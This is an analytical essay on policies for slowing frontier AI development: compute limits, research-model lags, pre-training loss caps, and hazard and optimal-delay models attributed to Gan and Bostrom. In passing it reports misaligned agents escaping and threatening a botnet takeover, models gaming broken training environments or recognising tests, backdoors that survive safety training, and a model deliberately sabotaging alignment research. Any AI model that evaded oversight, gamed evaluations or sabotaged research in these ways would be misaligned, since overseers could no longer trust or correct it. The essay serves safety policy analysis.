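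Rules that reserve compute for safety have a different problem, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. Finding out why a model ignores instructions, for example, may make it safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code from work done with their safety compute. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would then pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. However, it might also keep its best models and methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the most advanced systems. The group therefore suggests initially reserving at least about 5 percent of compute for safety and raising that minimum once the publication rules work.

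The lag on research models slows research most near the end of the takeoff period, when models are improving so quickly that a nine-month-old model is far behind the newest one. It also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Anthropic has begun a small version of the rule. According to Tech Trenches, it waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capability research, exempts safety and security work, and wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. In Gan's scenario, delaying development by a year requires a lag of 21 months.

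A risk ceiling serves the purpose of a slowdown most directly, and the AI Futures Project considers it the best rule if regulators can carry it out well. It gives a company reason to withdraw a model that misbehaves, or to choose a design that is less efficient but easier to monitor, which a simple limit on compute does not. But risk can't be measured directly, so several outside bodies would have to estimate it, with the same access as employees and under pressure from companies to find it low. A hostile government could also use such subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a compute limit that applied equally to everyone.

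### Gradual limits or a full stop

The case for gradual limits rests partly on uncertainty about where the critical window lies. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause which begins too early leaves researchers with models too weak for their work to achieve much, and prevents them from learning where the dangerous level is. Even a well-timed pause can have diminishing returns once researchers have learned most of what they can from the available models. A slowly rising limit keeps giving them somewhat stronger models to study. It also releases some of the overhang, so there is less to gain by breaking the limit.

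The essay proposes several limits that regulators could adjust as evidence arrives. A hard cap would restrict the total compute each company uses for research and development, and a tax would rise steeply just below the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would prevent a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. The cap on total compute matters more in the long run, because the final training run uses only about a tenth of a lab's research compute, and most improvements in algorithms come from the rest. Companies could earn a higher cap with an approved case that faster progress would be safe.

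As the essay acknowledges, caps of this kind bind the leading companies and let followers catch up. If a cap slowed only the leader in the earlier example and reduced its lead from three months to one, the unpaid part of the tax would grow from six months to eight. Stein-Perlman had warned that this is a problem, particularly if the leader is the developer most likely to pay the tax.

Supporters of a full stop can reply that uncertainty affects both policies. A regulator who does not know when to pause also does not know how fast to raise a cap. If researchers find during a pause that they need stronger models, governments can end it and let capabilities rise slowly. "No training" is also a simpler rule to write and enforce than a limit that changes every few months. Another option combines the two policies by stopping development until scientists understand the current models well, allowing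 one step up in capability, and then stopping again.

The case for gradual limits depends on harm increasing steadily enough for regulators to react. The essay accepts that a pause may be better if danger appears suddenly or without reliable warning signs, or if the necessary preparation would take longer than slow progress could allow. In the earlier example, a slowdown to a third of the usual pace gives the leader the same nine months as the six-month hold. If alignment took five years, both developers would have to slow to a twentieth of their usual pace, which would hardly differ from a pause in practice.

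### Measuring the pace of progress

Limiting progress requires a way to measure it. Compute is a poor measure when algorithms are improving, and tests of ability become less useful as models reach the top scores. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a measure that developers have used for years.

The measure applies to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability p it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent would have a loss of 0.99, and raising that probability to 47 percent would lower the loss to 0.76.

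Under a loss limit, developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as developing a successor to the present method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The limit would hold until the safety work was finished, whereas a six-month pause ends on a fixed date whether or not the work is done. On OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

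Pachocki acknowledged that the measure ignores improvements made after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this a central objection in a reply the following month. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

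| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was much more capable. Loss can also fail to track capability for years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all the company's progress in that period therefore came from later stages of training, and a loss limit just below GPT-4's level would have done little to slow that progress.

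Suppose both developers in the earlier example agreed to a six-month hold on pre-training but still progressed at half their usual pace by using reinforcement learning. The rival would catch up after six months instead of nine, and three months of the tax would remain.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pre-training alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can cause misalignment. The limit could then increase the alignment tax. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores give this some support, because the larger Fable 5.2 scored lower (2.67) than the small Haiku 5.5 (3.19), although larger models may also be better at recognising a test.

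Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because each lab measures it on its own data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that one can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared set of test text, but they worry more about cheating. For example, a company could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in training.

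A limit on loss would also leave labs free to look for better training methods while they waited, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes in its summary of Anthropic's reply. Those methods would form an overhang, ready for use when the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They consider it weaker than other ways of slowing down but useful as a first standard that developers could extend to reinforcement learning and the discovery of new algorithms. That seems right while pre-training is improving quickly, as it was at OpenAI in 2026, but a limit on loss could not be the main way to slow AI development if most progress came from later stages of training again.

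Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research, and auditors based inside the labs. Kaplan also suggests a waiting period before a lab uses a new frontier model to develop the next one. This is the lag from Gan's comparison, and it does not require developers to agree on a single scale of capability. Auditors need to know only when a model finished training and whether anyone is using it for AI research.

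## How much safety extra time buys

Limiting capability research can gain months, but this reduces risk only if researchers learn something in that time that protects later models. Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile, and he compared work on aligning them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

By September 2026, researchers could study serious failures directly in current models, which Amodei called a "gold mine". He argued that one or two extra years before critical capability, if developers spent them on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as those that escaped from OpenAI in July, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet.

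### What developers would do with the time

Amodei's essay proposes using the time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Operational excellence means doing reliably what engineers already know how to do. Anthropic had milder versions of the July incident, which Amodei attributes partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A training environment is a practice task with an automatic score, and a broken one may reward a model for cheating. Finding and removing these tasks is laborious but requires no scientific discovery, so a few extra months would very probably help.

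Progress in interpretability is much less predictable. Amodei says that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models. Nobody knows how much research it would take to read a model's goals reliably, or whether an extra year would bring researchers much closer to doing so. The first months of a slowdown would therefore bring the most reliable benefit, because developers can use them to work on faults they already know about. Whether a year or two would greatly reduce the risk depends more on the research that follows.

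### Two sources of danger

Li Gan's model of the takeoff period, which earlier sections used for its schedules, also puts numbers on the danger. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of that period to 1 at its end. The hazard, λ, is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control, given that it has not happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × (pace of capability progress)] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in use. It accumulates every month, because a model that runs for six months has twice as many chances to act against its developers as one that runs for three. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, so making the same advance more slowly leaves the total step hazard unchanged. S is the stock of safety knowledge.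 Each time S rises by 0.69, both hazards halve at the current capability level and every later one.

During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. A slowdown adds state hazard by keeping each model in use for longer. Either policy must therefore produce enough safety knowledge to outweigh the extra exposure. In the extreme case Gan tests, where safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

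### The arithmetic of an extra year

The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the sum of the monthly hazards. The scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives full-speed development a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, so H is 1.39. At the usual share of compute, safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, which removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A year of research adds 1.03, which reduces every later hazard to about 0.36 of what it would have been.

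Suppose a lab pauses development for a year at the start of the takeoff period, continues its safety research, and then resumes development as before. The cumulative hazard ahead falls from 1.39 to 0.49, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 39 percent. The lab's existing model stays in use during the pause and adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, which raises the probability to 40 percent.

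Safety productivity is how much a month of safety research reduces later risk. If it were half as high, a year of research would multiply later hazard by 0.60 instead of 0.36, and the probability of catastrophe would be 56 percent. The same equations give the following probabilities for longer pauses and weaker research, not counting the danger during the pause.

| Safety productivity | No pause | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
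|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's value | 75% | 39% | 16% | 1% |
| Half of it | 75% | 56% | 39% | 10% |
| A tenth of it | 75% | 71% | 68% | 56% |

The table keeps the full-speed risk at 75 percent in every row, which may understate the risk where safety research is less productive. A lab at full speed also does some safety work, and if that work protects less than Gan assumed, full-speed development is more dangerous. With the underlying dangers fixed and research productivity halved, Gan calculates a full-speed risk of 93.5 percent. A one-year pause would then lower the risk to about 80 percent.

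In Gan's baseline, extra time helps most early on. One extra month at the start of the takeoff period removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard. From just before month 16, an extra month increases hazard, because the model in use is by then so dangerous that running it for another month adds more hazard than the extra research removes.

### Where the inputs come from

The 75 percent figure is a judgment that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example", along with the 18-month takeoff period. The group said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. It also guessed that a regime of outside risk assessors could reduce the risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

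Gan then chose the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would produce this 40 percent. The model therefore assumes that a year lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and cannot be evidence for it. It can only show what else would follow if the guess were right.

The fitted productivity may also be too high. The AI Futures Project's 40 percent is a guess about a risk ceiling, which would also push companies towards safer models and designs, but Gan attributes the entire improvement to a year of research. If the other measures account for part of the improvement, a year of research alone achieves less.

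The benefit of a pause also depends on the starting risk. Gan cites a forecasting group, Samotsvety, that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. If that is the full-speed risk and productivity is the same, a one-year pause leaves a risk of about 10 percent. The pause removes the same proportion of the cumulative hazard in both cases, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 36 points in the first case and only 15 in the second.

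### Committing to a rule before productivity is known

A regulator has to write rules before anyone has measured safety productivity. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly hazard, set at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and a deadline. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up.

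Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times. With all of the lab's compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, so the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, which is the usual 18 plus the 12 of delay. If productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value, the task takes more than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

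This minimum is optimistic because a lab that devotes everything to safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore also tests a plan that a lab could carry out. The lab gives all its compute to safety research for a year, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its stock of chips has grown, so capability research needs only an eighth of its compute, and safety research gets the rest.

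This plan meets both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. At that level, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent. But customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have had over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, customers would lose only 4.1 percent under a milder plan. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the fitted value, Gan's results don't show whether any plan works.

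A regulator who cannot narrow the range has to let either the dates or the risk vary. Rules that fix shares of compute make the dates predictable, but the risk depends on how well the research goes. With a ceiling on monthly risk, the delay grows if research is weak. In Gan's scenario, meeting the ceiling requires a 12-month delay at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

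The ceiling can also raise the risk. If research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value and full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, Gan's version raises the probability of catastrophe by 20 points, because the monthly danger is lower but lasts much longer. In the same case, reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety lowers the probability by 15 points. Whether the ceiling raises the risk depends on how one models weak research. If halving productivity also raises full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, the same ceiling lowers the risk to 88.1 percent, but with almost 33 months of delay.

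### Research that must happen in sequence

Safety productivity depends partly on whether researchers can work in parallel. Suppose that six months of the nine-month alignment tax in the earlier example are work that a lab can divide among teams, such as searching many training environments for faults. The other three months are steps that each depend on the result of the one before: training a model, testing it, finding out why it failed, and training it again. With ten times the staff and chips, the first part takes 0.6 months and the whole job takes 3.6. With a hundred times, the whole job still takes slightly more than three months.

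If all nine months of work were divisible, a lab could avoid most of the delay by spending more, but if all of it were sequential, only time would help. Sequential work therefore strengthens the case for a slowdown rather than just spending more on safety. But it also means that moving chips from capability research to safety helps less than one would expect from the number of chips moved. Gan's model already assumes strongly diminishing returns to safety compute, and a field made up mostly of sequential steps would gain even less.

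The sequence also repeats as models improve. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety*, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure that the AI they build at the next stage will not destroy humanity. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so if there are four stages and each requires four months of successive tests, a single 12-month pause before the first would leave time to spare at that stage and perhaps too little at the other three.

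AI systems doing research could shorten some of these steps, because they write code and analyse results much faster than people do. It would be harder for them to shorten a training run that takes weeks or months, or to find out in a day how a model behaves after a month of continuous work.

### Stronger models to study, and models that do the research

Amodei's comparison with bacteria is about how much of what researchers learn from one model still applies to the next. In Gan's baseline, all of it does. If a lab pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period and gives the freed compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent. If half of the knowledge loses its value by the end of the period, the same pause lowers the probability only to 31 percent. Starting the pause at the best date instead of immediately lowers the probability by at most about 3 more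 percentage points in the cases Gan compares. On these numbers, how much of the knowledge carries over matters much more than when the pause starts.

Today's models are far better subjects for safety research than those of 2023, but we don't know how closely they resemble a system that surpasses human experts in every field. If the resemblance is weak, a year spent studying them could prove to be of little use, as Amodei believes a pause in 2023 would have been.

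The best reason to expect high productivity is that AI may do most of the safety research. The Anthropic employee's essay says that automated alignment research "helps a lot". For the same reason, the AI Futures Project wants the extra time late in takeoff, when smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. If AI tripled Gan's productivity figure, a one-year pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 percent to about 6 percent, not counting the danger during the pause.

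However, AI also speeds up capability research. Suppose it makes both kinds of research three times as fast and nobody slows down. Safety knowledge then grows three times as fast for a third as long, so developers reach the dangerous systems with about as much knowledge as they would have had without the speedup. They end up with more only if they use AI to accelerate safety research and hold back its use in capability research, as Anthropic's waiting period for new models does on a small scale.

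The AI that does the research must also be trustworthy. A misaligned model could produce alignment work that looks convincing but contains a deliberate flaw, so unless people check every result, some of the apparent progress might not be real.

### Knowing when a problem is solved

In Gan's model, safety knowledge always reduces risk. But real researchers can be wrong about what they have learned. If a pause ends because they believe a problem is solved, the safety gained depends on the strength of their evidence.

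Suppose a new training method has an even chance of producing an aligned model, and researchers have a test that 90 percent of aligned models pass. If only 10 percent of misaligned models pass, a pass raises the researchers' confidence that the model is aligned from 50 to 90 percent. But if half of misaligned models pass, because many recognise the test and behave well during it, a pass raises that confidence only to 64 percent. Repeating the test hardly helps, since the same models would recognise it again. The researchers need a different kind of evidence, perhaps from interpretability, so developing better tests is one of the most valuable early uses of extra time.

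The AI Futures Project points out that assessors also have to estimate the risk before any failure occurs, because a single failure could be irreversible. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. Aviation engineers can check such estimates against the records of many flights, but no comparable record exists for AI that could escape human control. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment.

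### A year or two, or many years

Optimists argue that the risk from AI depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The record so far gives this view some support. Some known failures had ordinary causes that careful work could remove, and even a critic, thezvi, accepts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice.

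Pessimists reply that success with today's systems is weak evidence about superintelligence. thezvi doubts that operational excellence and moderate caution would be enough for it. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks the field is more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system, even with help from AI, and calls the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous". The pessimists' best argument is that developers would be relying on new methods for systems they cannot fully understand, without being able to learn from the worst failures.

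Part of the disagreement is about how low the risk needs to be. A fall from 75 to 39 percent is a great reduction, but the remaining risk is not very small. Gan's equations can show how long a lab would have to pause at the start of the takeoff period to bring the total risk down to 5 percent. Unlike the earlier figures, these include the danger during the pause.

| Risk at full speed | Safety productivity | Pause with the usual safety compute | Pause with the freed compute on safety |
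|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Gan's value | 21 months | 10 months |
| 25% | Half of it | 45 months | 20 months |
| 75% | Gan's value | 47 months | 19 months |
| 75% | Half of it | Not possible | 43 months |

In the case marked as not possible, continuing to use the current model while research proceeds slowly would by itself carry a risk of more than 5 percent.

The same model can produce "a year or two" or "many years", depending on inputs that nobody has measured. Someone who starts from a 25 percent risk and expects extra compute to speed up safety research can reasonably think that a year would be enough. Someone who starts from 75 percent and thinks the research is mostly sequential will want four years or more. If safety knowledge loses its value as models improve, every pause in the table would have to be longer. The optimists have good evidence about faults that researchers can already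 see and reproduce, but much less for the claim that a year or two would give anyone high confidence about systems far beyond today's.

The measures Anthropic has adopted or proposed would gain less time than either side wants. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Anthropic wants for new models would delay AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks if the company followed it throughout takeoff. Its six-week delay in pre-training, during which other research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Even five months is only half the shortest pause in the table. A slowdown of many years would far exceed the American lead over China, so Lifland concludes it would probably require an international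 agreement.

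## What delay costs and how it can backfire

The estimates of what a pause achieves mostly assume that a lab later resumes at its old pace. But the chips built during the pause would probably let it progress faster than before, which can cancel part of the benefit.

### Restarting with more chips

In Gan's calibration, compute doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A lab that pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff period restarts at about twice its former pace. If it again gives half its compute to capability research, it finishes in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end of takeoff by only about five months.

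The lost months also mean less time for safety research. If the lab restarts as fast as its chips allow, a one-year pause with the usual safety compute therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe under Gan's equations from 75 percent to about 52 percent, instead of 40 percent.

These figures assume that an advance in capability is equally dangerous however fast the lab makes it. Gan acknowledges that a faster restart could add risk if haste itself is dangerous. Nobody has measured how much danger haste adds. In the second half of the capability gain, the restarted lab moves 35 to 40 percent faster than a lab that never paused. To cancel the whole benefit of the pause, this extra speed would have to make each advance about 2.5 times as dangerous, or about 1.8 times if safety research were half as productive.

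A fast restart also has an advantage in this model, because the lab spends less time with each dangerous system. For this reason, a one-year pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing. A pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the probability, because the lab would spend the year running a much more dangerous system.

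The most direct remedy is to limit the pace after the pause, as in Gan's plan for restarting a year late on the original schedule. But this limit is harder to keep after a longer pause. After one year, the lab needs an eighth of its compute to match the old pace. After three years it would need less than 1 percent, so a small violation would speed up progress a great deal. Better algorithms would make the problem worse, because the same chips would achieve more.

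*We're not ready* warns of a "partial pause" that bans large training runs but leaves companies free to improve hardware, algorithms and post-training. When such a ban ended, progress could be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race could be more intense. Governments could also limit chip production during the pause, but this would be politically difficult because chips have so many other uses.

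### Belrose's case against a pause

The AI researcher Nora Belrose included overhang in a broader case against a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she argued that a pause would weaken alignment research, make a sudden jump in capability more likely and move work to places where it would be done less carefully.

Belrose argued that a pause would hamper alignment research because researchers learn by trying a method, watching how the model behaves and correcting what went wrong. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Belrose compared this with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to experiment on and produced mostly theory. Belrose thought this theory achieved very little and that some of it was misleading.

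Amodei's later explanation of why a pause made little sense in 2023 supports this part of the case, but it is a much weaker objection to a slowdown now that researchers have serious failures to study in existing models. Slower progress would also give researchers more chances to correct mistakes if a new generation of models arrives before they have understood the last one.

Belrose was also optimistic about alignment. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, acts on the whole network, so Belrose expected it to remove a secret plan to harm people. But most of Canale's planted backdoors survived ordinary safety training when trainers did not know the trigger, which is a reason not to rely on gradient descent to remove such plans.

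Belrose calculated that chips would become 16 times as cost-effective over a ten-year pause, which could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. This overhang could build up much faster. In Gan's calibration, total compute grows 16-fold in two years because companies buy more chips as well as better ones. However, companies might buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train new models.

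Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual unless a pause disrupted it. That assumption looks weaker now that AI does part of the research. If a rapid takeoff is likely even without a pause, the risk of causing one is a weaker reason to reject a pause, and safety knowledge gained before the takeoff is more valuable.

### Slowing only the careful developers

Belrose's third argument is that the researchers who care least about safety could keep working during a pause, either by moving to countries without one or by working for foreign labs from home. Illegal labs could rent computers abroad, and a company might design a model that falls just outside the legal definition of a frontier system. Belrose thought a treaty covering every important country was very unlikely, and even less likely if powerful AI was only three to ten years away.

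Voluntary restraint can have the same effect. Grace reports an objection from the writer Scott Alexander that criticism of AI companies mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful ones, so the reckless ones build advanced AI first. Similarly, Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause with a national security exemption could shift work to the military, where there would be less transparency and perhaps less competent alignment research.

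Some rules that slow a leading country make the world less safe if its rival keeps racing. In Gan's two-country scenario, a ceiling on monthly risk and a lag on research models both lower the danger from the leader's own AI but raise the global danger. They slow the leader late in the takeoff period, when the follower can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly, so the follower does not get this late chance to catch up.

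Slowing down unilaterally doesn't always backfire. In the same scenario, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, and 29 percent if the leader pauses for a year to do safety research. But the lower figure assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI protects everyone from the follower's. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk is still 79 percent even when both countries pause for two years.

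Restraint can spread without a treaty, which is the best reply to the objection about reckless rivals. Grace points out that countries barely pursue human cloning or human genetic modification, though doing so might make them more competitive, and that this restraint required no explicit coordination. AI offers a greater military advantage than either, so it would be safer for a country to restrict all its large developers at once and to slow them by no more than its lead over foreign rivals.

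Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead to pause. Such a pause needs no new enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom notes that current leads are only a few months.

A worldwide ban would close most of these gaps, but if it outlived its purpose, development could not continue anywhere. Belrose opposes even a workable global pause, fearing that the institutions enforcing it could become a permanent tyranny. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) cites scientists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which was temporary, and the bans on human cloning, which governments may never lift. A narrower agreement would carry less of this risk. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are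 idle.

### Dangers and deaths during the wait

A pause does not stop people from misusing the AI that already exists. Bostrom lists new biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a major war among the dangers that near-superintelligent systems could bring before anyone releases a fully superintelligent one. A more advanced, aligned system might help counter such threats, as well as natural pandemics and other dangers unrelated to AI.

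This argument is stronger against a delay of decades than against one of months. More capable AI could also increase several of the same dangers before it helped reduce them. During a pause in capability research, people could still use existing models to develop vaccines or find security flaws. But if existing systems were already enough to make a catastrophe likely each year, waiting would be dangerous whatever happened in alignment research.

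The largest certain harm from delay is the loss of medical benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, almost that many lives would be lost in a year's delay. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

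### Bostrom's optimal delay

In his paper, Bostrom works out this comparison in detail, likening the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His analysis is person-affecting, meaning he counts only the interests of people who already exist. He also assumes that superintelligence arrives in a single launch, which either kills everyone or succeeds.

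Without superintelligence, the average person in the model has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

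People can also delay launching superintelligence while safety research lowers the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times below. The columns show the chance of extinction if people launched it today, and the rows show how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year.

| Risk removed per year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
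| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | Never launch |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Higher starting risks justify longer waits, but faster safety progress can either lengthen or shorten them. Long waits make sense when safety research is slow but still useful. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if it works very quickly, the risk soon becomes low enough to launch.

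If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, it is 18 percent after one year, and the chance of success has risen from 80 to 82 percent. That is a relative gain of 2.5 percent, but in the model 2.5 percent of people die each year. The gain and the loss almost balance from the beginning, so the best wait is only eight months.

This result depends heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent a year because that rate, held constant, gives an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day in a population of eight billion is only about 0.8 percent a year, since most people are far from old age. At that rate, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because today's population would age and its death rate would rise. Even so, the model greatly overstates the harm of short delays.

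Other assumptions matter less in most cases. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the one before. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people are also averse to gambling with their lives, it rises to 8.4 years.

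In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research works best once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once AGI exists, the rate rises to 70 percent a year for about four months, drops to 25 percent for a year, and then returns to 5 percent. The best pause before release is about nine months if the starting risk is 20 percent and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

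If people could also choose when AGI arrived, their best strategy in the model would be to develop it as fast as possible and then pause. At either of these starting risks, they would launch 3.7 years earlier than in the default scenario. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Clark (2026) summarises the paper in *Import AI 445* as saying that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky.

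The advice to hurry first is the riskiest part of the analysis in practice, because it works only if developers stop when they reach AGI, which is when the commercial and military rewards for continuing are greatest. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has full control over the timing and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

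Long timelines could also make a slowdown less harmful, whether or not they make an agreement easier to reach. If medicine greatly reduced ageing without superintelligence, people could wait for safer AI with less fear of dying first. Bostrom notes that this kind of progress is more plausible if AGI is still decades away. In a version of his model where AGI already exists and carries a 50 percent risk, such a breakthrough would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

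A more basic disagreement is about whose interests count. The old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy, who have more time to wait. People not yet born lose little from a delay but everything from extinction. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile when future generations are counted, if the delays lowered the risk of extinction. He told a reader of the 2026 paper that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered.

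*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that deploying AGI at a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Better safety techniques might then lead them to launch sooner, which would offset some of the safety gained.

### When another month is worth taking

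Another month of delay is worth taking if it removes more future danger than it adds. Gan compares the protection gained from a month of safety research with the danger of running the current model for that month. Adding the other costs of delay gives

m × A > w + d + o.

- m is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes.
- A is the total danger still ahead, on the cumulative scale of Gan's hazard model.
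- w is the danger from running existing AI for another month.
- d is the chance that someone dies in that month from a cause that safe superintelligence would have prevented, including other catastrophes.
- o is the danger that the delay itself creates, through overhang or a shift to less careful developers.

At the start of the takeoff period in Gan's scenario, m is 0.086 and A is 1.39, so the left side is about 0.12. The danger w is about 0.002, and Bostrom's death rate adds another 0.002. Delay is worthwhile unless o exceeds about 0.115 a month. For someone who gives great weight to future generations, d consists almost entirely of catastrophes that would prevent those generations from existing, which strengthens the case for waiting.

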